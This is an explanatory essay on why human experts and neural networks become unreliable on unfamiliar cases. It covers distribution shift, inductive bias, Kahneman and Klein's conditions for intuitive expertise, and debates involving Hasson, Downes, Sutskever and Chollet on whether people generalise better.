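# Unreliability outside familiar conditions in human experts and neural networks

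## What it means to face cases unlike those one has learned from

Human experts and artificial neural networks both acquire skill from examples, and both tend to do best on cases that resemble those examples. A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by trial and correction. Such networks label photographs, read medical scans, play board games and write text. Doctors and chess masters learn more slowly and by other means, but they also have to generalise. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, describes generalisation as reasoning from the properties of things one has observed to the properties of things one has not. Machine learning has more exact terms for the ways generalisation fails, and most of them apply fairly well to people.

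### Fitting a network to examples

Suppose engineers want a network that names the disease in a photograph of someone's skin. They collect photographs with correct diagnoses. The network guesses a diagnosis for each photograph, a formula called the loss scores how bad the guess is, and the training procedure moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure repeats this many thousands of times, on one small batch of photographs after another. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that this amounts to minimising the average loss on the training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk. The engineers want to lower the expected loss over the whole population that the examples came from, and they hope that minimising the empirical risk will do so.

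A learner can reasonably hope that what it learned from examples will hold for later cases, as long as those cases come from the same population. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result that, as the sample grows, the average over the examples converges to the average over the population. This result applies only to the population from which the examples were drawn. The training distribution is the range of cases a learner has learned from and how often each kind occurred.

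Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the distribution of the cases that come later, the test distribution. Let $h$ be the fitted network, $x$ a case, $y$ its right answer and $\ell$ the loss. In the form that Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use, the two expected errors are

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\big[\ell(y, h(x))\big], \qquad R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\big[\ell(y, h(x))\big]$$

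and the generalisation gap is the difference between them, $R_Q(h) - R_P(h)$. (Many textbooks use the same phrase for the difference between error on the training examples and error on fresh cases from $P$. More data shrinks that difference. More data from $P$ need not shrink this one.)

Training lowers $R_P$ but never uses $Q$, so a low $R_P$ does not limit $R_Q$ without an assumption about how the two distributions are related. Theorists have proved upper bounds on $R_Q$ under such assumptions. Chen and Xia's bound is the sum of $R_P$, a measure of how far the cases have shifted, and a measure of how far the answers have shifted, assuming that neither the network's output nor the loss changes abruptly as its inputs vary. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) report in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that no guarantees are available for the general case.

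### A clinician and a classifier

A constructed example makes the point with very little mathematics. A clinician works in a town practice where 95% of patients have a common form of some illness and 5% have a rare form. She diagnoses 90% of the common cases correctly and 40% of the rare ones. Her overall accuracy is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%.

She then moves to a referral hospital, where half the patients have the rare form. Her accuracy there is

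0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 40% = 65%.

The clinician is exactly as good at each kind of case as she was before, so the gap of 22.5 percentage points comes entirely from the change in the mix of cases. A classifier, which is a network that assigns each case to a category, would produce the same numbers if it had the same two accuracies and saw the same mixes of cases.

Her overall accuracy of 87.5% was also a poor guide to her skill with rare cases. If she had got every one of them wrong, her accuracy in town would have been 85.5%, and if she had got every one right, it would have been 90.5%. Her skill with the rare form could therefore change her overall accuracy by at most five points in town, compared with fifty at the hospital. For the same reason, improving on rare cases does little to help a procedure minimise average error. With the town's mix of cases, an improvement of one percentage point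 on the common form lowers the average error as much as an improvement of nineteen points on the rare form.

A fall in accuracy on unfamiliar cases is therefore weak evidence that people and networks share a limit, even though both show it. Any predictor with uneven skill will show it, including a lookup table. The informative questions are why accuracy on the rare form was only 40% before the move, and what the learner does afterward.

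### A different mix, a different rule, a new kind of case

Distribution shift is a change between the cases learned from and the cases now faced. The move to the hospital was the mildest kind, a changed mix of familiar cases. If the new mix is known, the standard repair, described in the textbook chapter, is to weight each training example by the ratio of its kind's frequency under $Q$ to its frequency under $P$, then fit again. In the example, each rare case would count ten times (0.50 / 0.05) and each common case about half (0.50 / 0.95). The drawback is that a few rare examples then carry half the weight, but the training data still contain the information needed.

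Sometimes the relation between cues and answers changes instead. Suppose the town's mix stays at 95 to 5, only two diagnoses are possible, and a revised diagnostic standard reverses the right answer for one in five common cases, picked at random. A clinician or classifier that keeps answering as before is now right on 10% of the reclassified cases, down from 90%. Overall accuracy falls to 72.3%, although the patients look just like last year's. Weighting the old examples differently will not help, because their labels are out of date. In the textbook chapter's extreme version, all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats with no change in the pictures, so no learner could detect the switch from the pictures alone.

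Suppose one patient in ten has a disease that neither the clinician nor the classifier has ever encountered, and the rest come in the old proportions. The old record determines accuracy only for the other nine tenths, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 78.75% to 88.75%. Chen and Xia make the same point formally. If a region of cases has zero probability in the training distribution, that distribution does not determine the right answers there, and an expected error that depends on them can take arbitrary values. The weighting repair also fails here, because it would require dividing by zero. Tamang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier for dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox. If "dog" and "cat" are its only labels, it cannot be right. A clinician can say that nothing fits, but a classifier can do so only if its designers gave it some way to reject a case.

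The technical names do not match this division, which causes some confusion. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. This covers both a changed mix of familiar photographs and a classifier that trained on photographs and now receives only cartoons. In label shift, the answers change in frequency but each answer still produces the same cues, as when a disease becomes more common. This can change how strongly a cue supports an answer. For example, a rash is better evidence of measles during an outbreak. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, and Tamang and colleagues put the fox in this category as well.

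Researchers also call test data out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever its distribution differs in any way from that of the training data. For comparing people with machines, it is more useful to call an input OOD only if the training distribution would never or very rarely produce it. By that standard, the rare form of the illness is uncommon but not OOD, since it makes up one case in twenty.

Real shifts are seldom easy to identify. The textbook chapter recounts the case of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it could do so by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, none of which would separate sick from healthy among actual patients. The training error was low, but it measured how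 well the classifier told students from older patients, not how well it detected the disease.

### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of its data to others that fit equally well, such as a preference for simple rules. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, use a toy problem to show how this preference can succeed or fail. The problem has sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the right label for each is its first digit. If a learner trains on the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If the training strings are instead chosen by coin toss, a learner with the same bias very probably finds the true rule, because the training cases cover the problem better.

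A learner biased toward copying the first digit would have scored perfectly even on the bad sample. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that learners cannot do without biases and rely on data alone. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any prediction rule makes no errors on exactly one of them, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on the last, so averaged over all eight it is wrong half the time. A rule that expects the past to continue therefore does no better on this average than a rule that expects the reverse.

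The calculation gives every sequence equal weight, and its result depends almost entirely on that assumption. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. A more modest lesson survives their criticism. Any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have an inductive bias, and it will do well only where that bias fits the world.

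In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are far more regular than a random draw from all possible datasets, and that neural networks have a bias towards regular patterns that suits much of this data. They rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still fitted correct labels more readily than random ones, though the tables looked nothing like pictures. They also point out that the no free lunch theorem concerns whole problems on which a learner does badly. It does not explain why a network that has mastered a problem fails on an unusual input, though people often confuse the two.

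The theorem applies equally to people and machines, because it covers any mapping from data to conclusions. Ilievski and colleagues cite it when they contrast statistical systems with human learners, noting that it applies in the absence of prior knowledge. If people generalise better, it must be because they have better-suited biases. Ilievski and colleagues agree, writing that people bring common-sense expectations about physical objects and other people's behaviour, which come from evolution, experience or both.

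### Expertise, and the record of what a learner has met

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) follow the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson in defining expertise as domain-specific knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance on tasks in the domain. An astrologer who reasons fluently and consistently about the stars but predicts nothing is not an expert under this definition, because it requires superior performance. The performance must also be reproducible, which rules out success due to luck. The definition is limited to a domain partly because researchers have found that superior performance in one field transfers little to others. Skill at escaping checkmate, in Larrick and Feiler's example, has nothing to do with skill at detecting fraud.

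An expert, on this definition, resembles a network with a low $R_P$. Performance can be reproducible only over some range of cases, and the definition does not specify how far that range extends beyond the cases that built the skill. Hours of practice do not show this either, because many hours spent on elementary cases provide a large sample from a narrow distribution. Typical estimates of the practice needed for expertise are about 10,000 hours, though some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000, and Larrick and Feiler stress that people stop improving when their practice no longer challenges them.

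In principle, one can say exactly what distribution a network learned from, because its training data are a finite collection of files. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the complete training data of an openly published language model, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and finds verbatim matches to the model's output within seconds. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so even with this system it is hard to establish that the model has never met something. Most developers do not let outsiders examine their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, and the companies did particularly poorly on training data.

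Nobody could compile a full list of the cases a person has learned from. The nearest attempts put cameras on infants' heads. For *SAYCam*, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) recorded three children for about two hours a week, from the age of six to eight months until they were between 24 and 31 months old. They note that a child's whole visual experience from birth to two and a half would be about 100 times larger than their dataset. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of this kind holds 863 hours from 31 children, or some 28 hours per child. Such recordings also leave out what evolution contributed. Whether a given case is out of distribution for a particular adult is therefore open to dispute, which need not be true for a network with published data.

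Experts and networks both become unreliable on unfamiliar cases, but views differ on whether the same limit on generalisation explains both declines. One view is that it does, since both kinds of learner rely on patterns from their past and lose accuracy where those patterns no longer apply. A second is that people generalise better because they can apply their knowledge of rules, causes and concepts to new cases, while a network has only correlations. A third is that the answer depends on how researchers set up the comparison, above all on what they count as unfamiliar and how much earlier learning they allow each side.

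## The case that experts and networks share the same limits

The best premises for the view that experts and networks go wrong for the same reason come from a paper about people. The psychologist Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose quick judgements served them well, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often such judgements are flawed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to settle when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and to their surprise they mostly agreed. Their answer supplies four premises:

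1. Skilled judgement is the recognition of patterns stored in memory.
2. People learn such patterns only where reliable cues exist and feedback corrects their mistakes.
3. Nothing in that learning guarantees accuracy on other cases.
4. A wrong judgement feels much like a right one.

If all four also hold for neural networks, then a doctor facing a disease she has never seen and a classifier given a kind of picture it was not trained on are in the same position. Kahneman and Klein do not draw this conclusion, and the machines in their paper are mostly simple statistical formulas.

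### Judgement as recognition

Kahneman and Klein take their definition of skilled intuition from Herbert Simon, who did early research on chess expertise and wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, which supplies the answer.

Klein's studies of fire commanders fit this definition. Commanders usually thought of only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two when they had no time to compare many. They drew that option from patterns built up over more than a decade, then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers went through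 particular incidents with them and found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature.

A trained network also produces an answer without showing which cues it used, and its engineers usually cannot list them either. Hinton said in his Nobel *Banquet speech* (2024) that AI of this kind "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". *Bongard* (2026), which trains models to form direct judgements about situations, starts from Kahneman and Klein's account of how intuition develops.

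Humans and networks are less alike in how much experience they need to learn to recognize things. A child does not need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats, as Kahneman and Klein remark, but an image classifier that starts from random weights usually does. "Recognition" may therefore refer to two processes that reach similar results from very different amounts of data, and a learner that needs fewer examples may also generalize further beyond them.

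### Valid cues and good feedback

Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists, but only under identifiable conditions. Kahneman and Klein name two. The setting must be "high-validity", meaning that it contains cues that reliably indicate what is the case or what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Poker is a high-validity setting even though any single bet can lose, because players who are skilled at spotting favourable bets win more over time. Stock picking is not, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved the price. Long-range political forecasting isn't either, and Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

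In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which professions develop real expertise:

| Experienced professionals did well | Experienced professionals did poorly | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

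Shanteau attributed good expert judgement partly to predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback. He also thought it helped if experts were judging something stable, such as a soil sample, rather than something that changes, such as a patient in therapy.

For a network, the counterpart of a valid cue is a real regularity in the training data. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels. The network reached close to 100% accuracy on the training images but learned nothing that helped it label new ones. When trained with correct labels, the same design did about as well on the training images and could also label new ones. A stockbroker who can explain every past price movement is in roughly the same position as the network trained on shuffled labels.

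Misleading regularities are worse than having none. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments that contain them "wicked", and gave the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked his suspicions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he spread the disease himself. Because this made his predictions come true, more practice would only have made him more confident in them.

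A network could end up in the same position if engineers retrained it on outcomes that its own predictions had helped cause, for example if a hospital moved every patient the network flagged to an infected ward. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) uses "wicked" more broadly, for settings with changing rules, novelty and sparse feedback, and asserts that language models cannot cope with them at all. It also recounts Hogarth's view that people in such settings need to switch from intuition to deliberate analysis, which implies that people have a second resource besides intuition.

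People and statistical procedures differ most where the cues are real but weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies that compared clinical judgement with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. One reason is that people are inconsistent. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula almost always beat the clinician it was based on. An environment can therefore be too noisy for a person to learn from but still good enough for a statistical procedure, so the two may be reliable under different conditions.

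### No guarantee elsewhere

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is typical. An auditor may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

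Klein was thinking of experts who meet an unfamiliar situation in their usual job, such as the paper's example of a crew fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. That is close to an OOD input. Kahneman was thinking of professionals who use knowledge that serves one purpose for another, which is more like giving a network a task that its loss function didn't measure. The neonatal nurses' cues suggest how badly this can go, because a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who came from an adult ward and trusted the patterns she had learned there would read those cues backwards.

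Machines have much the same requirements as human experts. According to Kahneman and Klein, replacing a professional with a formula requires, among other things, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete.

Neither experts nor networks are guaranteed to be reliable in unfamiliar conditions, because feedback can correct only the judgements that receive it. This premise is the easiest to defend, but it doesn't show that the two are equally reliable. Two learners can both lack a guarantee while one is right on nine unfamiliar cases out of ten and the other on three. Showing that experts and networks lose accuracy to the same degree, or on the same cases, requires measurement.

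### Wrong answers that feel right

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Nearly everyone immediately thinks of 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Shane Frederick in which about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

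Kahneman and Klein conclude that no subjective marker distinguishes a correct intuition from one produced by a crude shortcut. Confidence often depends much more on the consistency of the available information than on its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can be very convincing. Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

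A classifier's counterpart to this feeling is the score it gives each label. A typical classifier converts its outputs into percentages that add up to 100. If a classifier with labels only for dogs and cats is shown a fox, the two scores must still add up to 100, and one can be much higher than the other. The comparison is inexact because engineers can check scores against results and adjust them, whereas Kahneman could not adjust his feeling even with the statistics in front of him.

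### Brains as fitted networks

To explain this similarity in behaviour, Hasson and colleagues argue that brains acquire many of their abilities as networks do, by adjusting a huge number of connections until they fit a huge number of examples. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without understanding the problems it solves.

A direct-fit learner interpolates, judging a new case from nearby old ones. Extrapolating beyond the range of the old cases normally requires knowing the rule that produced them. To show the difference, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve (a regular wave) between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. The network predicted the curve's height at new points in that range as well as the sine formula does, but its predictions were poor outside it, as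 far as −15 and 15. They also trained a network to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out exactly 3 and 4. It could continue waves at 3 and 4 but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

Hasson and colleagues do not regard this as a serious defect. They made a new curve that followed the sine wave between −5 and 5 but varied randomly outside that range. A learner that inferred the sine formula from the middle section would be badly wrong elsewhere. When they retrained the original network on 30,000 points from the whole range, it predicted new points accurately across that range. They think the real world is more like the new curve, too complicated for a simple rule, and that a learner that samples it densely enough will rarely need to extrapolate.

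Their requirements for success overlap with Kahneman and Klein's. The world must have structure, and the learner must sample it densely and widely. The learner also needs a great many adjustable connections, a suitable goal, and some constraint that keeps it from fitting noise.

Their best evidence about people is face recognition. People often have trouble recognising faces from ethnic groups they have rarely met, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Hasson and colleagues argue that a network trained only on Western faces will have the same trouble with East Asian ones, apparently for the same reason, a lack of exposure. After training on 200 million images of 8 million people, though, the same design could identify people it had never seen. Hasson and colleagues also predict that a network trained on 5,000 faces, roughly the number a person knows, would perform much as people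 do, but did not test this.

The rest of the evidence is less direct. A brain has over 100 trillion adjustable connections, and a child hears several million words a year, so brains could learn by direct fit. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* concludes from simulations that direct fit is a viable way of learning to see. *Computational origins of shape perception* finds that large enough networks can learn to perceive shape from recordings of what human adults or chicks see. None of this shows that brains learn by direct fit. The Brief's *Does the brain learn like AI models?* (2026) summarises a study in which Raugel and colleagues compared the signals that adjust a network's weights with recordings of brain activity. The signals predicted activity in higher visual areas, but the timing and spatial order were wrong. Hasson and colleagues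 can accept this result, because they allow that brains may use a different learning rule and claim only that brains and networks both depend on dense sampling.

Anyone can see where interpolation ends for the sine curve by reading the edges off the axis, but there is no such way to find the edges for sentences or medical cases. People may then be tempted to count every success on a new case as interpolation and every failure as extrapolation, and no experiment could refute a theory used in that way.

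### Downes's reply

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, extends the idea from skilled intuition to knowledge in general. Downes (2022), in *Connectivism*, holds that learning is the growth and adjustment of connections in a network, and that knowledge "is recognition", which is close to Simon's formula. Downes points out that someone trying to find their mother in a crowded bus station looks until a pattern matches, rather than applying rules. What people can recognise depends on what they have encountered. Many people today would recognise Arnold Schwarzenegger in a picture made of dots, but nobody could have done so before he was born.

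Ilievski and colleagues disagree, writing that people cope well with out-of-distribution data and reason from causes, whereas statistical systems typically rely on correlations. Downes (2025) replies that people and networks learn "in more or less the same way". He says much of the case against this criticises older machine learning, and gives the appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem as an example. When Ilievski and colleagues turn to recent generative models, he thinks their charge changes from "it can't" to "we don't know how it does it". He dismisses their claim that people have strong common-sense expectations as an academic way of saying "we just know". Rowe (2026) is similarly impatient, and suggests in *Human cognition has the same limitations we criticise in LLMs* that the strength of people's denials may reveal more about human psychology than about the models.

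Downes is right that the no-free-lunch theorem does not help his opponents, but this is because it applies to people too, not because it is old. He dismisses common-sense expectations too quickly. The claim that people bring useful expectations to a task is a claim about their inductive bias, and experimenters can test it by giving people tasks where those expectations do not help.

Downes also comes close to making the claim himself. In a later post, he attributes the "almost-magical" abilities that people credit themselves with to a wider range of experience from all the senses and a large number of connected neurons (Downes, 2026). Ilievski and colleagues also appeal to experience, alongside evolution. The remaining dispute is whether this experience gives people something different in kind, such as knowledge of causes, or only more of what networks have.

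Even on Downes's account, people and networks could have quite different limits in practice. If people have sampled more of the world, many cases that are strange to a network will be familiar to people. Downes (2026) himself wrote that networks and brains overlap but "are not the same". In an interview with Panke, *If we want better AI, we have to become better people*, he described a kind of expertise that is "more practice than memory". He found it hard to imagine an AI having it in quite the same way, though he allowed that a robot might develop such habits over time.

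### Deliberate reasoning and the sense that something is wrong

Simon's definition covers only fast judgement. Psychologists often distinguish System 1, which is automatic and almost effortless, from System 2, which is slow, controlled and used for tasks like multiplying 17 by 24. The procedure for multiplication works equally well on numbers that nobody has multiplied before, so a person who can fall back on it is not confined to familiar cases. Klein's fire commanders also used more than recognition, since they tested their first idea mentally before acting on it.

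Hasson and colleagues concede much of this. They write that human thought at its best looks for the general rules people need in qualitatively new situations, and that networks, unlike people, fail badly at extrapolating across contexts. They reply that System 2 can arise only from the fitted connections of System 1. This is probably true, but it does not answer the objection, because a process built from interpolating parts need not share their limits. A person who recognises digits by interpolation can still do long division on numbers they have never seen.

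Hasson and colleagues were writing in 2020, and current language models can also work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Hinton's contrast between intuition and reasoning therefore fits them less well than it fits an image classifier. A study led by Jake Russin, as reported by TUN, found that people and AI systems combine flexible learning from the situation at hand with slow, incremental learning in similar ways. Deliberate reasoning is thus evidence that neither people nor networks are confined to recognition, but it does not by itself give people an advantage.

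People often don't use System 2, and a defender of the shared-limits view can cite this too. Half or more of the students apparently did not check their bat-and-ball answer, though checking takes a few seconds. But a failure that so little effort would prevent is not a limit on what someone has learned.

Kahneman and Klein themselves raise a more awkward objection, which is that genuine expertise includes the ability to notice when a situation is anomalous. Some physicians realise that a patient's features fit no familiar category and start searching deliberately for the diagnosis. Structural engineers know when a question belongs to a chemical engineer. Experts who can do this don't have to rely only on the answer that feels right.

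The paper reconciles this with the absence of a subjective marker by noting that experts can often see when a situation breaks a familiar pattern but are poor at telling which of their own intuitions come from skill. Seeing the break is a kind of recognition, because it depends on knowing what is typical. Engineers can therefore, in principle, give a network a counterpart to this ability, such as a measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

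Noticing anomalies helps only when the change in conditions is visible. When the diagnostic standard changes, the patients look the same as before. The typhoid physician had no reason to find anything odd on his ward, because the patients he suspected of having typhoid kept falling ill.

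## The case that people generalise in a better way

Researchers who think people generalise better accept that human experts fail in unfamiliar conditions, but argue that networks fail much more readily, even after far more practice. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and co-authored the 2012 AlexNet work on image recognition, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called the difference "super obvious" in the same interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

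Sutskever tried to explain why models with excellent test scores had so little effect on the economy. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The fix introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first. He partly blamed the way companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers choose the problems, and Sutskever suspects they take ideas from the tests they want models to do well on. This would do little harm if the models' skills carried over well enough to ordinary work, but he thinks they don't.

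Models have improved a lot since then, so the story about the bugs may no longer be typical. Sutskever's wider argument is mostly about how people learn, so it depends less on that story.

### Two students and a teenage driver

Sutskever imagines two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and memorises the techniques. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the 100-hour student will have the better career. He says models are like the 10,000-hour student but even more so, because engineers collect every past contest problem and then generate extra ones.

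This partly supports the shared-limits view, since the 10,000-hour student is a person. If people who train intensively on narrow material also develop narrow skills, then part of the models' trouble comes from what engineers train them on. Sutskever sees the human advantage in the 100-hour student, who has what he calls the "it" factor. When Patel asked what corresponds to this student's preparation before the 100 hours, Sutskever could only say that he had known someone like that when he was an undergraduate.

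The example is hypothetical and would prove little even if it were real. Someone who does very well after 100 hours of practice was probably more able to begin with, which could explain the better career by itself. To find out whether heavy practice makes people's skills narrower, researchers would have to compare equally able students who practised for different lengths of time.

Sutskever's other example is a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice, without a teacher scoring every turn. He argues that learner drivers can do this because they sense immediately how well they are doing. He compares this sense to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well things are going before the final result arrives. Chess players who lose a piece know at once that they made a mistake. A model without a value function may take thousands of steps towards a solution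 and learn nothing until it receives a score at the end.

However, Sutskever thinks a model without a value function can learn everything that a model with one can, only more slowly. The teenage driver is therefore evidence that people learn faster, but not that they cope better on unfamiliar roads.

Sutskever suspects that evolution built part of the human value function, in the form of emotions. He recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple. He admits exceptions, such as addiction and, when food is abundant, hunger. Hunger is a good example of distribution shift in people, because it served their ancestors but now misleads them.

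### The argument from mathematics and programming

One reply to Sutskever is that people learn quickly because evolution has already given them much of the ability they need. He accepts this for vision, hearing and movement. He says he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although he had spent most of his time at home and had seen little variety. The teenager who practises driving for ten hours therefore starts with eyesight that evolution may largely have provided.

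He doubts that the same reply works for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he argues, that suggests people "might have just better machine learning, period".

People are not reliable enough at mathematics to support this argument, as their mistakes on the bat-and-ball problem show. Recent skills can also draw on old abilities, as programming does on language and planning. Programmers also learn from textbooks written to suit human learners.

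A better method and a better prior are also less distinct than they sound, because a method that works well for both driving and algebra must have an inductive bias that suits both. Sutskever can still be right if that bias is simple and general rather than a large store of knowledge about particular subjects. He seems to mean this, since he says that the human advantage is probably "not so much a complicated prior".

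Sutskever has not said what the better method is. He told Patel that he had opinions about it but could not discuss them freely, and he said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. In July 2026 he said that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had "research that is worthy of scaling up". According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the company had not yet released any notable models or papers. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation about a model that keeps adjusting its weights while people use it, but Sutskever had stayed silent.

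### Three separate claims

Sutskever claims that people need less data than networks, break down less when conditions shift, and use a different mechanism. Other writers also combine these claims, although each could be true without the others.

A learner can need little data and still do badly when conditions change. Hunger takes almost no learning, yet it guides eating poorly where food is plentiful. A learner can also cope with changed conditions without a sophisticated mechanism. Ilievski and colleagues say that instance-based methods, which store past cases and judge a new one by those most similar to it, can do this if engineers represent the cases suitably. And if brains learn as networks do but from a better starting point, people will need less data despite using the same mechanism.

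Sutskever describes the students and the driver by their hours of practice, so these examples are mainly relevant to the claim about data. He also calls people's robustness "staggering" but gives no measurements of it.

### How much experience people need

Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) uses this idea to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. He objects to measuring skill alone because engineers can give a system as much skill as they like through unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

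Chollet uses chess as his example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. A chess program may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind the program to the researchers who created it. This is his reply to the common accusation that critics of AI change their standard for intelligence each time a machine masters a new task. He holds that a task demonstrates intelligence only if it consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks.

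Chollet's formula, greatly simplified, divides the difficulty of generalising to a task by the sum of the learner's prior knowledge and experience. Suppose a person and a network reach the same level of skill at equally difficult tasks. The person had 90 units of relevant prior knowledge and needed 10 units of experience, while the network had no prior knowledge and needed 100 units of experience. They get the same score, because prior knowledge lowers the score as much as experience does.

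Those who think people generalise better disagree about why. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people learn from few examples largely because of prior knowledge. If they are right, Chollet's measure, which corrects for prior knowledge, removes much of the human advantage. The advantage should remain if Sutskever is right that it lies in the learning method.

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles designed to need only knowledge close to what people are born with. A successor, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The test puts people and models in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling them the objective. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the test's designers wanted to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their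 actions, which they equate with learning efficiency.

Counting actions is a fair way to compare how learners perform in the new environment, but it leaves out everything they encountered beforehand. A model may need few actions because engineers had already trained it on an enormous amount of material, and Chollet warned in 2019 about skill gained this way. A person's earlier experience is also hard to count. Sutskever says that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's training data, but the fraction depends on whether the count includes years of seeing and hearing.

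Other writers question whether Chollet has defined intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. The definition matters little here, because sample efficiency is worth comparing whatever one calls it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more relevant worry, that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

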